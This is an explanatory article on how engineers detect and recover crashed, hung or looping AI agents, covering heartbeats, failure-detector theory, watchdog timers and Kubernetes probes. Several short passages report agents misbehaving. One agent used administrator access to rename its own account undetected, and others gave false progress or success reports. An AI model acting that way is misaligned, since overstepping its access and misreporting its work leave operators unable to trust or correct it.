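# Watchdogs, heartbeats and supervision trees for crashed or stalled AI agents

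## What can go wrong with a running agent, and why it cannot report it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again. A program called the harness runs this loop, executes the model's tool calls (such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request), and manages the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish or termination.

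An agent's run can stop unexpectedly or get stuck, like any long computation, and the agent usually cannot report the failure itself. Most of the remedies come from engineers of distributed systems and embedded devices, who have dealt with this problem for decades. These remedies include heartbeats (small messages that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running), timers that reset a frozen device, and processes whose only function is to restart other processes.

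Agents need such remedies more than they used to, because runs have become long and people no longer watch every step. In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a repeat in which 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. If each agent failed just once per thousand hours of work, the team would still see nearly thirty failures during the run. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers a longer project, in which the company's staff directed dozens of agents over 24 days.

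### The parts of a run

The thousand-agent team is a useful example because Martin explains how its parts fit together. Each agent had a sandbox, an isolated environment on its own small virtual machine, where harness code ran the agent's loop. The model ran outside the sandbox, and every request to it went through a gateway to Anthropic's model service. The same gateway carried traffic to a shared code repository and a shared database, where the agents claimed tasks and logged finished work. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers.

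Any of these pieces can fail while the others keep running. The model service may go down, return an empty reply, or refuse requests because the account has hit a rate limit or spent its budget. It can also reject a particular request because of its content. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter refused a request from the orchestrator, and the refusal ended the whole loop.

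Tool processes fail in more ordinary ways. A command never returns, a browser freezes, or a server the agent started in the background dies. The harness also has bugs. It may fail to parse the model's output, or it may shorten a long history to fit the model's input limit and drop the record of completed work.

When an agent starts or directs sub-agents, one agent can wait on another whose condition it cannot check. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting the state of agents, and counts 15 pairs in which such waiting can occur among 6 agents and 1,225 among 50. A team can also stop making progress while every agent in it is running. Anthropic reported that early attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

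If the host machine fails, the harness and the tools fail with it. The Anthropic team ran about 100 agents on one shared machine before moving to separate virtual machines. According to Martin, the shared machine ran out of memory, disk or processor capacity so often that the team had to stop or restart more than half of those runs.

### Crashes, hangs, retry loops and slow runs

From outside, all these faults show up in a few forms. In a **crash**, the agent's process or session ends, or can no longer continue. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a two-week run of 16 agents, each inside a small shell script that started a new session whenever the last one ended. One agent accidentally ran a command that killed every shell process around it, ending both the agent and the script that would have started its next session. A session that stays open but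 answers every further prompt with the same error has also crashed, for practical purposes.

In a **hang**, the process exists but takes no further action. Typically the harness has started a command and is waiting for output that will never come.

In a **retry loop**, the agent keeps repeating the same or equivalent steps without result. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, but sent the question to somebody else. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with the task unfinished.

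Hangs and retry loops together make up **stalls**: the run is alive but its task does not advance.

A slow run has nothing wrong with it. The agent may be compiling a large program for three hours, or waiting for a person to approve a purchase. An observer who sees only a lack of new output cannot tell this from a hang. Some cases are borderline. Carlini found that the agents, which had no sense of elapsed time, would spend hours running tests if left alone. The tests were real work and each one finished, but the project made little progress. To fix this, Carlini added a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample of the tests.

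A mechanism that looks for silence or repetition cannot detect a run that finishes on time with a wrong answer, because the process stays healthy, its steps need not repeat, and it ends when it should. Catching the error takes tests, reviewers or some other check on the content of the work. In 95 failed runs from two public collections, Wang and colleagues counted 72 that ended with a wrong output and 23 that gave no answer. A language model classified the runs, and the tasks were question answering and programming in sandboxes, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that even a perfect stall detector would miss many failures.

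### What 255 bug reports show

The most detailed count of how agents fail in ordinary use comes from user complaints. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the public issue trackers of four projects. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are command-line agents, and LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents.

The researchers began with all 32,373 issues that users had opened by April 2026. Keyword filters removed feature requests, questions and similar issues, leaving 18,161 bug reports, and then removed bugs that occur before the program calls a model, leaving 11,288. The researchers then kept only reports that had attracted enough discussion, with a threshold that varied by project. Codex and Gemini CLI reports needed either a linked code change or comments from three people other than the reporter, while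 LangChain reports needed both. Two of the researchers classified the remaining 3,037 reports by hand, each spending about 150 hours. They kept the 255 in which the failure appeared only because the model gave a particular response and the harness handled it badly.

| Symptom | Codex | Gemini CLI | LangChain | CrewAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 56 | 33 | 5 | 14 | 108 |
| Crash | 2 | 23 | 37 | 9 | 71 |
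| Error in the output | 6 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Retry loop | 11 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 33 |
| Hang | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 82 | 90 | 47 | 36 | 255 |

A silent error is a wrong result given in fluent prose with no warning. An error in the output is a raw error message that appears in place of an answer while the session still works. External monitoring is meant to catch crashes, retry loops and hangs, which account for 113 of the 255 cases.

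Crashes make up 37 of the 47 LangChain reports but only 2 of the 82 for Codex, partly because the harnesses handle faults differently. In 62 of the bugs, the model called a real tool with an argument value that the harness or the tool could not handle. LangChain tends to pass the resulting exception upwards, and 11 of its 12 cases were crashes. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases were retry loops. The same model error can therefore end a run in one product and cause a loop in another. Making a harness more tolerant of errors may well replace crashes with loops, which are harder to see.

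These numbers count reports, not failures per run, and nobody knows how many runs produced them. Chen and colleagues also excluded every bug that did not depend on a specific model response, including problems with the network or with streaming data. The same rule excludes crashes caused by a host running out of memory. Since dead connections and overloaded machines are typical causes of hangs, the count of nine is a poor guide to how often agents hang. A hang also gives the user no error message to paste into a report, which probably lowers the count further. All four projects develop their harnesses in public, and the study could not cover closed products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

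### Why a failed agent cannot announce its failure

For an agent's report to arrive, the model has to write it, the harness has to pass it on, and the machine and the network have to carry it. A crash interrupts at least one of these steps, often by disabling the component that would have sent the report. Gosmar and colleagues start from the premise that an agent that has crashed or hung cannot be trusted to report its own failure, so their proposed status server infers the failure from missing heartbeats. Their proposal is a first draft, published for discussion, but the premise does not depend on the details of the protocol.

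It is less obvious why a hung agent cannot report the problem, since its process still exists. A language model computes only when the harness sends it a request. In the ordinary loop, the model is not running while the harness waits for a tool, so it cannot notice that ten minutes have turned into three hours. If the tool never returns, the model never gets another turn in which to report the delay.

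Retry loops are a partial exception, because the model runs at every step and sometimes detects the problem. A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, in 17 of them by the erring agent or its orchestrator, for instance in a progress log that recorded a loop. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. The agent that waited for Alex Turner issued status reports throughout, but they were wrong because Turner had never received the question.

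A false report of progress or success hides a failure that silence would at least hint at. Chen and colleagues cite a Codex session in which the agent said in its last message that work was continuing, although its turn had already ended. In 25 of the 26 Magentic-One runs that the content filter cut short, the script around the agents still printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so the runs appeared to have finished normally to anyone reading only the output.

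A failure therefore has to be reported by something that survives it. A working harness can report that the model service is down or that a tool has exceeded its time limit. If the harness itself dies, another process has to detect it, and if the machine dies, a different machine has to report it. Carlini's restart script ran where the agent it was supposed to restart could stop it, and one command ended both.

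### Detect, stop, restart, resume

An outside observer can keep running when the agent fails, but it has less information about the agent. Gosmar and colleagues write that a crashed or hung agent "looks just like a slow one", so the observer must judge under uncertainty whether the agent has failed. Waiting too long wastes money and delays whoever depends on the result, while acting too soon kills a healthy run, perhaps hours into a computation that was about to finish.

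The next step is **stopping** the failed run in a safe state, meaning one in which the system can be left without further harm and without further action by the agent. Ending the process may fall well short of that. The agent that was looking for Alex Turner had, earlier in the same run, used its administrator's login to rename its own account "Alex Turner". The account kept the false name after the run ended, and nobody but the agent had known about the change.

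Restarting an agent replaces its old process with a new one. This is safe only if the old process has stopped, since otherwise two agents work on the same task and may overwrite each other's files or send the same message twice. Restarts also need a limit, because a fault that recurs at every start would otherwise cause endless crashes.

**Resuming** means continuing the task from a recorded point, so that eleven days of work are not lost. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would still have had it. These judgements come from reading logs, since nobody reran the agents. A saved state helps when a machine runs out of memory, but it does little for an agent that got stuck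 because of its saved plan.

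## Heartbeats and timeouts

The simplest way to detect a crashed process from outside is to have it send regular messages, called heartbeats, and notice when they stop. An observer, called a failure detector, restarts a countdown at each heartbeat and treats the process as failed if the countdown runs out. The detector keeps a list of suspected processes, which can wrongly include a healthy process whose heartbeats arrive late. This error is called a false suspicion.

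The Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues published as version 0.1 in October 2026, is a current design of this kind for agents. No standards body has endorsed the proposal, and the draft lists a reference implementation and trials by independent adopters as possible next steps. Its numbers are therefore design choices rather than measured results, but they are specific enough to follow a heartbeat through every step.

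### From heartbeat to suspicion

The harness normally sends the heartbeat, because the model computes only when the harness calls it. A heartbeat that harness code sends on a timer also contains nothing the model wrote, which helps because capable agents under pressure may fabricate success, as Steinder and Franke of IBM warn in *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026). Some agents are functions that a cloud platform starts on demand for a single call, so they have no process to send heartbeats between calls. For these, the protocol recommends that a longer-lived component, such as the orchestrator, report on the agent's behalf.

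The agent first registers with a status server and declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. Any later message from the agent counts as a heartbeat, including a report that it has started a task. Messages about the agent from other components do not count.

The deadline is 2.5 declared intervals after the last message, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. Operators may change the multiplier to any value of 2 or more.

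When the deadline passes, the server sets the agent's state to "unreachable" and notifies subscribers, such as a dashboard, an alerting system or the orchestrator. In the draft's example, a web-browsing agent has declared a 10-second interval, and its last message arrives at 17:01:39. The server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04. The agent's last known task stays on display, labeled as stale.

Only the server may assign the state "unreachable". The protocol has a separate state, "crashed", for when a supervising process or an adapter has detected that the agent ended abnormally. An operator can therefore tell whether a crash was observed or the server only inferred from silence that the agent was unreachable.

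Any new message from the agent lifts the suspicion. If the agent stays silent for a long time (the draft recommends 24 hours), the server may treat it as offline and discard its live state. Before a normal shutdown, an agent sends a farewell message, and the server stops the countdown for that agent.

A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is still running and that the network still carries messages. If a separate thread sends the heartbeats, they continue even when the agent's main loop hangs. The draft therefore advises sending them from the main loop, but then a harness that blocks while a tool compiles for three hours would stop sending heartbeats, and the server would mark a healthy run as unreachable. The draft partly addresses this with progress counters, which help distinguish stalled runs from slow ones.

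### Heartbeats or polling

An observer can also poll the agents. It sends each one a question at regular intervals and suspects that any agent that does not answer has failed. Polling differs from heartbeats in practical ways, but a missing answer is just as ambiguous as a missing heartbeat.

Gosmar and colleagues prefer heartbeats to polling for large fleets. If five monitoring programs each poll 1,000 agents every ten seconds, the agents have to answer 500 polls a second. If each agent instead sends a heartbeat to one server every ten seconds, the server receives 100 a second. An agent behind a firewall can usually open an outgoing connection to send a heartbeat, but it cannot accept an incoming connection from a monitoring program. Polling also misses any change of state that begins and ends between two polls.

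Polling, however, can work with agents that nobody can modify, if they already have a status page, and an answer proves that messages travel in both directions. The draft includes a limited form of polling. An agent may register a web address for checks, and when its heartbeats stop, the server may send one request there. If the agent answers, the operator learns that it is still running and that the fault is probably in the reporting path, but the agent remains under suspicion.

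### Why no deadline is certain

An observer cannot determine for certain whether a silent process has crashed or is only slow by extending the deadline, because a healthy process's next heartbeat may always arrive a second after the new one. The observer can be certain only if there is a limit on how long messages and computing steps can take, since it can then wait past that limit. The internet and overloaded machines have no such limit.

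*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may die unannounced. In a consensus problem, several processes each start with a value, 0 or 1, and must agree on one of them. Databases face this problem when several machines must either all save a transaction or all discard it. In the paper's asynchronous model, delays have no limit and processes have no synchronized clocks. The result holds even though the network in this model delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

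The proof follows undecided states, meaning those from which both outcomes are still possible. At least one starting state must be undecided. Otherwise, two starting states would differ in only one process's value and lead to different outcomes. But if that process were dead from the start, the others could not tell the two states apart and would decide the same way in both. The proof then shows that, from any undecided state, the system can deliver whichever message is next in line and still reach an undecided state. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every process keeps working and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

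The theorem rules out a guarantee that a protocol will finish, but it allows protocols that almost always do. According to the paper, the result does not make such problems unsolvable in practice, but solving them requires more realistic assumptions about timing.

In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) ask how good a fallible detector has to be. They describe detectors by their completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed process permanently. Accuracy limits mistakes about healthy processes, and in its strictest form the detector never suspects a process before it crashes. Neither property is useful alone, because a detector can be complete by suspecting every process or accurate by suspecting none.

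Both properties can be weakened and still be enough for consensus. Consensus is solvable if a majority of processes keep working and two conditions hold from some point onwards: at least one working process permanently suspects each crashed one, and at least one working process is not suspected by any of the others. The detector may keep making mistakes about all the remaining processes forever. No algorithm can guarantee these conditions in a fully asynchronous system, because it could then be used to solve consensus, which the 1985 theorem rules out. But real networks behave regularly for long stretches, and the conditions only have to hold until the protocol has finished.

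Chandra and Toueg also sketch how to build such a detector from heartbeats. When the observer receives a message from a process it suspects, it withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that process. If an agent sometimes goes silent for a minute, and the timeout starts at 25 seconds and grows by 10 seconds after each mistake, the observer would falsely suspect the agent four times. The timeout would then be 65 seconds, and the false suspicions would stop. The observer would also be slower to notice a real crash from then on, because the scheme never shortens the timeout.

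Timeouts work only if a wrong suspicion does no lasting damage. In Chandra and Toueg's consensus protocols, a detector that never stops malfunctioning can prevent processes from deciding, but it cannot make two of them decide differently. If an agent goes silent and the orchestrator merely sends new work elsewhere, a false suspicion only causes some delay. If the orchestrator starts a replacement, the old agent may still be working in the same files, unless a lease (a permission that expires) keeps it out. Chandra and Toueg mention a harsher remedy from Isis, an older toolkit for distributed programs, which forced any wrongly suspected process to crash so that applications never saw the detector make a mistake. A harness that kills every agent it suspects follows the same policy and loses some healthy runs as a result.

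### The price of a short deadline

*On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) provides three measures for choosing a deadline. Detection time is the time from a crash until the detector permanently suspects the process. Mistake recurrence time is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next. Mistake duration is how long a false suspicion lasts. A single accuracy percentage is not enough to compare detectors. In the paper's example, two detectors are both right about a healthy process 75% of the time, but one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long.

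With a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds, the Agent Status Protocol detects a crash in 15 to 25 seconds, plus a small network delay. If an agent crashes just after sending a heartbeat, the server doesn't notice until the full 25-second timeout has passed. If it crashes just before its next heartbeat is due, 10 of those seconds have already passed, so the server notices 15 seconds after the crash.

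To estimate the rate of false suspicions, suppose the network drops 1% of heartbeats independently. One lost heartbeat leaves a gap of 20 seconds, which is within the deadline, but two in a row leave a gap of 30 seconds, which exceeds it. An agent sends 8,640 heartbeats a day, and the chance that one arrives and the next two are lost is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01, so each agent is falsely suspected about 0.86 times a day. Each false suspicion lasts about 5 seconds, until the next heartbeat arrives. With a deadline of 3.5 intervals, a false suspicion requires three lost heartbeats in a row, and the rate falls to about 0.009 a day.

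| Interval | Deadline | Crash noticed after | False suspicions per agent per day | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.5 intervals (25 s) | 15 to 25 s | 0.86 | 28 hours |
| 10 s | 3.5 intervals (35 s) | 25 to 35 s | 0.009 | 117 days |
| 5 s | 4.5 intervals (22.5 s) | 17.5 to 22.5 s | 0.0002 | 16 years |

On these assumptions, ten more seconds of waiting remove 99% of the mistakes, and more frequent heartbeats do better still at almost no cost.

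At 0.86 false suspicions per agent per day, the server is right about a healthy agent 99.995% of the time. That is more than accurate enough for a dashboard, but far from accurate enough for automatic restarts in a large team. With the 25-second deadline, the thousand-agent team that repeated the Fermat proof would have produced about 1,020 false suspicions. At one failure per thousand hours of work, it would have had about 29 real failures, so about 97% of the restarts would have hit healthy agents. With the 35-second deadline, there would have been about ten false suspicions.

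The Agent Status Protocol counts its deadline from the arrival of the last message, as most simple timeouts do. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera find two faults in this method. A heartbeat that travels unusually fast starts the next countdown early, so the following heartbeat is more likely to miss its deadline. And if the last heartbeat before a crash arrives late, the crash is detected late by the same amount. In their algorithm, the observer waits a fixed time after each heartbeat was due to be sent, then checks whether it has received that heartbeat or any later one. The detection time then has an upper limit that does not depend on the network, and no other detector with the same limit and heartbeat rate is right more often. The basic version needs synchronized clocks.

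They also show how to calculate settings from requirements. In their example, the detector has to detect a crash within 30 seconds, make at most one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. The network drops 1% of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. The procedure gives an interval of 9.97 seconds, with a check 20.03 seconds after each sending time. The interval is just under 10 seconds so that the sender can send three heartbeats before the check, counting the one sent at the start. The last goes out 0.09 seconds before the check, and a mistake requires all three to be lost or late. With an interval slightly above 10 seconds, only two would fit.

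For an agent that sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds over a network with millisecond delays, the two faults of the simple countdown hardly matter, but the assumption that losses are independent matters a great deal.

### Real losses come in bursts

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera note that independence holds in practice only when heartbeats are far enough apart, and that the interval needed depends on the system. In *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues report a week of measurements in which a computer in Switzerland sent a heartbeat to one in Japan about every tenth of a second. Neither machine failed during the week, so any suspicion of failure would have been false.

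About 0.4% of 5,845,712 heartbeats never arrived. The losses fell into 814 gaps averaging 28 heartbeats each, whereas independent losses would have formed about 23,000 gaps, nearly all of a single heartbeat. The five longest gaps ran from 495 to 1,093 heartbeats, or from about 51 seconds to nearly two minutes.

An agent that sent a heartbeat every 10 seconds over that link would have lost at least five in a row in each of these five outages, so both the 25-second and the 35-second deadline would have expired every time. With the measured loss rate of 0.4%, the formula for independent losses predicts about one false suspicion a week with the shorter deadline and one in five years with the longer. The real link would have produced at least five false suspicions in one week with either deadline. Sending heartbeats more often would not have helped, because a one-minute outage loses every heartbeat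 sent during it.

Heartbeat losses cluster because a single fault can cause many of them. When a connection goes down, a host runs out of memory, a cloud provider pauses a virtual machine, or the status server restarts, every heartbeat is lost until the fault ends. The clustering is probably stronger for agents than in the experiment, which used a bare protocol that never resends lost packets. The Agent Status Protocol sends its messages over HTTP, and the layers beneath HTTP do resend, so scattered losses become short delays and outages cause most of the remaining losses. Rejected heartbeats also cluster, because a server that no longer accepts an agent's credential rejects every later heartbeat. The agent then becomes "unreachable" while it continues to work.

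The table above therefore overstates how much a slightly longer deadline can help. To tolerate outages, the deadline has to be longer than they are, which means minutes on a link like this one. For a run that lasts days, noticing a crash a few minutes late may well be acceptable.

### Phi: a level of suspicion

A fixed deadline has to suit both a quiet network and a congested one, and both a dashboard and an automatic restart. The detector that Hayashibara and colleagues built separates these concerns. It reports a number, phi, that rises as the silence continues, and each program that uses it chooses the level at which to act. After t seconds of silence,

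phi = −log10 P(a heartbeat arrives more than t seconds after the previous one).

The detector estimates this probability from the stored arrival times of the latest heartbeats (1,000 in most of the experiments). It computes the mean and variance of the intervals between them and assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the intervals have a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. After 13 seconds, the silence is three standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds that level with a probability of 0.00135, so phi is about 2.9. Phi is 0.8 after 11 seconds and 6.5 after 15. On a less regular network, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, phi would be only 0.8 after 13 seconds and would not reach 2.9 until 19. An application that acts when phi reaches 1 should be wrong about 10% of the time. The error rate should fall to about 1% at a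 phi of 2 and about 0.1% at 3.

Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master process that hands out jobs to workers and uses several levels of phi to decide how to handle a silent worker. At a low value, it stops giving the worker new jobs. At a moderate value, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others, and at a high value, it removes the worker from its list and frees the worker's resources. An agent orchestrator could follow the same steps, starting with the least disruptive and most reversible.

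But the percentages depend on the normal distribution, which lost heartbeats do not follow. If the network drops 1% of the same 10-second heartbeats, the occasional 20-second gaps raise the standard deviation in the detector's records to about 1.4 seconds. When the next heartbeat goes missing, phi climbs to about 12 before the following one arrives. Taken literally, a phi of 12 means there is one chance in a trillion that the sender is still alive, although the network loses one heartbeat in a hundred. The experiment shows the same pattern. The rate of mistakes fell steeply between thresholds of 0.5 and 2, as late heartbeats stopped causing suspicions, and again between 8 and 12, as single losses stopped causing them. Detection time rose sharply beyond a threshold of 10 or 11.

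In the same data, phi performed about as well as the detector of Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, slightly better with aggressive settings and slightly worse with cautious ones. Phi is more flexible, and several widely used systems have adopted it. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* implements the same formula for programs that run across many machines, and Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* offers it for clusters. A University of Illinois lecture slide, *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra*, gives a detection time of 10 to 15 seconds for the Cassandra database with a threshold of 5. Not everyone has found the added complexity worthwhile. In a 2013 Assembla discussion of Akka's default, *Replace the PhiAccrualDetector with a simple timeout detector*, one participant said that most users in practice tune only the length of pause to accept, which is effectively a timeout.

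Many agent runs end before a window of 1,000 samples fills, which takes 2.8 hours at one heartbeat every 10 seconds. Smaller windows fill sooner but made more mistakes in the experiment. Where any message counts as a heartbeat, as in the Agent Status Protocol, the intervals also depend on what the agent is doing. An agent may send a dozen messages within a minute and then only its regular heartbeats during a long tool call, so the intervals are far from normally distributed.

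### Asking other observers

When an observer hears nothing from a process, the observer itself may be at fault. SWIM, a protocol in which the members of a group of machines monitor one another, partly addresses this by asking other members to check the process too. *Lifeguard*, by the HashiCorp engineers Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), describes how this works. HashiCorp's Consul software uses SWIM in groups of more than 6,000 members.

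Once per period (by default one second in HashiCorp's version), each member sends a short query to one other member. If no reply comes within half a second, it asks a few other members to query the same target and pass on any answer. An indirect reply shows that the target is alive and that only the direct connection is bad. If neither route produces a reply, the member marks the target as suspect and spreads the suspicion through the group. A target that is alive hears of the suspicion and sends out a denial. If no denial arrives in time, the group declares the target failed. The number of messages each member handles does not grow with the size of the group.

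A denial works only if it reaches the accuser and the accuser processes it in time. An overloaded member reads its incoming messages late, so replies and denials seem to be missing and it accuses healthy members. The HashiCorp engineers reproduced this on 100 virtual machines by overloading some of their processors. Four overloaded machines were enough to cause hundreds of false suspicions in which both the accuser and the accused were healthy.

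The Lifeguard extension has each member score its own recent trouble from 0 to 8. The score rises by one when a query fails, when an expected message from a helper does not arrive, or when the member has to deny a suspicion that it has failed. A successful query lowers it by one. The member multiplies its waiting times by the score plus one, so at a score of 8 it waits 4.5 seconds for a reply instead of the normal half second.

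Lifeguard also gives a suspected member less time to deny a suspicion as more members independently report it. In a group of 128 with the cautious settings, a member that alone suspects another waits 63 seconds before declaring it failed. The wait drops to 37 seconds if one other member reports the same suspicion, 21 seconds if two do, and 10.5 seconds if three do. A member that is slow to process messages does not see these confirmations, so it keeps the long wait, as it should. Any member that queries a suspect also tells it about the suspicion at once, so the suspect can start its denial sooner.

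The engineers ran 128 members on one large virtual machine and repeatedly paused message handling at up to 32 of them. Across these trials, false suspicions of healthy members fell from 339,002 with plain SWIM to 5,193 with Lifeguard. Of these, the number raised by other healthy members fell from 1,326 to 25. The median time to notice a real interruption stayed at about 12.4 seconds, while the time for the slowest one in a thousand rose from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds. More aggressive settings cut the median by about 45%, and healthy members still raised 68% fewer false suspicions than with plain SWIM. The engineers were testing their own product with artificial pauses, but the results were similar in the 100-machine trial, where Lifeguard produced no false suspicions between healthy machines until 32 machines were overloaded.

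Agents seldom watch one another in this way, but an agent that calls another often notices a failure before any server does. The Agent Status Protocol lets an agent report that a call to another agent timed out. The server shows the report next to the silent or supposedly healthy agent's own status but does not change that status in response. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several independent reports should be able to change it, and how many would be needed. Lifeguard's results support using agreement among reports at least to shorten a deadline.

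The check on the observer's own health is easier to adapt to agents. If 300 agents on separate machines all stop sending heartbeats within the same ten seconds, the fault is more likely in the status server or its network connection. A harness that restarted all 300 would turn a short outage into a large loss of work.

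## Watchdog timers, service managers and container probes

When a status server stops receiving an agent's heartbeats, it reports that the agent may have failed and leaves the response to someone else. A watchdog timer takes a fixed action itself when a deadline passes. In its original form, it is a hardware countdown that resets the device at zero. The program on the device has to keep restarting the countdown before then, which engineers call feeding the watchdog. If the program crashes or hangs, it stops feeding the watchdog, and the device reboots without human help.

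A watchdog timer reboots any machine that doesn't feed it, even a healthy one. The guide to FortrOS, a Linux-based operating system, describes a machine that rebooted about every five minutes during early development. The machine started its services and joined the network, but no program was feeding the timer in its chipset. The reset bypassed Linux's normal shutdown, so the machine printed no message explaining it. The reboots stopped once the developers enabled the timer's driver. An agent on such a machine would lose its unsaved work at each reboot, and its logs would end abruptly.

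A plain watchdog accepts feeding at any moment, so it misses a program stuck in a short loop that contains the feeding instruction. CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide to Linux in vehicles, treats incorrect or off-schedule feeding as a sign of a fault. Feeding can be off schedule because it comes too early, and a windowed watchdog resets the device in that case too. If a control loop normally takes 80 milliseconds, its designer might accept feeding only between 60 and 100 milliseconds after the last time. A program that skips most of its work and feeds the timer after 30 milliseconds then causes a reset. An agent harness can fail in a similar way when every model call immediately returns an error, because its loop then runs much faster than normal.

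The classic mistake is to feed the watchdog from a timer interrupt, which pauses the main program at regular intervals to run a short routine. The routine usually keeps running when the main program is stuck in an endless loop, so the watchdog never expires. To avoid this, engineers have each task in the main program set a flag when it completes a cycle. The program feeds the watchdog only if all the flags are set, and then clears them. A harness that sends heartbeats from a separate thread has the same problem, because that thread can keep sending them when the main loop is stuck.

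### The Linux watchdog and systemd

Linux presents the hardware timer as a file, usually /dev/watchdog, and a program feeds the timer by writing to that file. Some timers can trigger an action a few seconds before the reset, which gives the system a chance to record what was happening.

The timer is easy to disarm by accident. Red Hat's *About the Kernel Watchdog* warns that wdctl, the command that displays the timer's settings, also switches the timer off unless the "nowayout" option is enabled. An agent with administrator rights that runs wdctl to check for a watchdog could therefore disable the machine's last protection.

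TQ-Group's *Using systemd to control the hardware watchdog* notes that only one process can hold the watchdog device. A machine that runs fifty background services therefore needs one process to monitor them all and reset the timer. On most Linux machines, systemd, the service manager that starts, stops and restarts these services, can do both.

An administrator turns on systemd's monitoring of a service by setting a time limit called WatchdogSec. The service must then regularly call sd_notify with the message "WATCHDOG=1". The systemd manual recommends sending it at intervals of half the limit. With a limit of 30 seconds and a message every 15, systemd detects a hang between 15 and 30 seconds after it begins.

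When the limit passes, systemd marks the service as failed and ends it with the SIGABRT signal, according to the manual text in Zhang (2018), *Make Watchdog Signal Configurable*. This signal normally makes Linux save a copy of the program's memory, which can show where the program was stuck. A separate setting determines whether systemd then restarts the service.

A harness could run as such a service if its main loop keeps sending the messages while a tool runs. Otherwise systemd would kill it 30 seconds into a long compilation.

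### Kubernetes probes

Many companies run their services, and increasingly their agents, on Kubernetes, which distributes containers (isolated packages of a program and its files) across many machines. It groups related containers into pods. On each machine, a program called the kubelet starts, checks and restarts the containers.

Instead of waiting for messages, the kubelet polls each container with a check called a probe. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, it can run a command inside the container, send a web request, open a network connection, or make a remote call in a standard health-check format. An administrator can use these checks for three purposes:

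- A startup probe gives a slow program time to start. The kubelet holds back the other probes until it succeeds, and kills the container if it never does.
- A liveness probe detects a program that is running but can no longer work, and leads to a restart.
- A readiness probe detects a program that cannot take requests at the moment. Kubernetes stops sending it traffic but leaves it running.

A readiness probe has no effect on an agent that fetches its own work, because Kubernetes responds to a failed probe only by redirecting incoming requests. In Anthropic's thousand-agent team, for example, agents claimed tasks from a shared database. An agent that works this way could keep claiming tasks after its pod failed a readiness probe.

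Kubernetes' documentation includes a sample liveness probe with these settings:

| Setting | Meaning | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| initialDelaySeconds | Wait before the first probe | 0 s | 10 s |
| periodSeconds | Time between probes | 10 s | 5 s |
| timeoutSeconds | Time allowed for an answer | 1 s | 3 s |
| failureThreshold | Failures in a row before a restart | 3 | 3 |
| terminationGracePeriodSeconds | Time to shut down before a forced kill | 30 s | 30 s |

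Detection takes longest when the program hangs just after answering a probe. The next three probes start 5, 10 and 15 seconds later. Each fails after three seconds without an answer, so the third failure comes at 18 seconds. In general, the longest detection time is

failureThreshold × periodSeconds + timeoutSeconds,

which gives 31 seconds with the default settings. If the program hangs just before a probe, the example takes only 13 seconds. A program that hangs immediately after its startup probe succeeds takes 23, because the initial delay of 10 seconds comes before the first liveness probe.

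The kubelet then sends the container a shutdown request, and kills it if it is still running after the grace period. A hung program may well not respond to the request, so up to 48 seconds can pass before the old process is gone. A team might set a grace period of an hour so that agents can finish their current work before planned maintenance, but then a hung agent would also keep its container for an hour. In Kubernetes, the administrator can set a separate, shorter grace period for containers that fail a liveness probe.

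### Growing delays between restarts

If a program fails again soon after a restart, the kubelet waits longer each time. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes an immediate restart after the first crash, then delays that double from 10 seconds to a maximum of five minutes. This keeps a single faulty container from taking up all the kubelet's time. A program that crashes as soon as it starts would restart about 16 times in the first hour.

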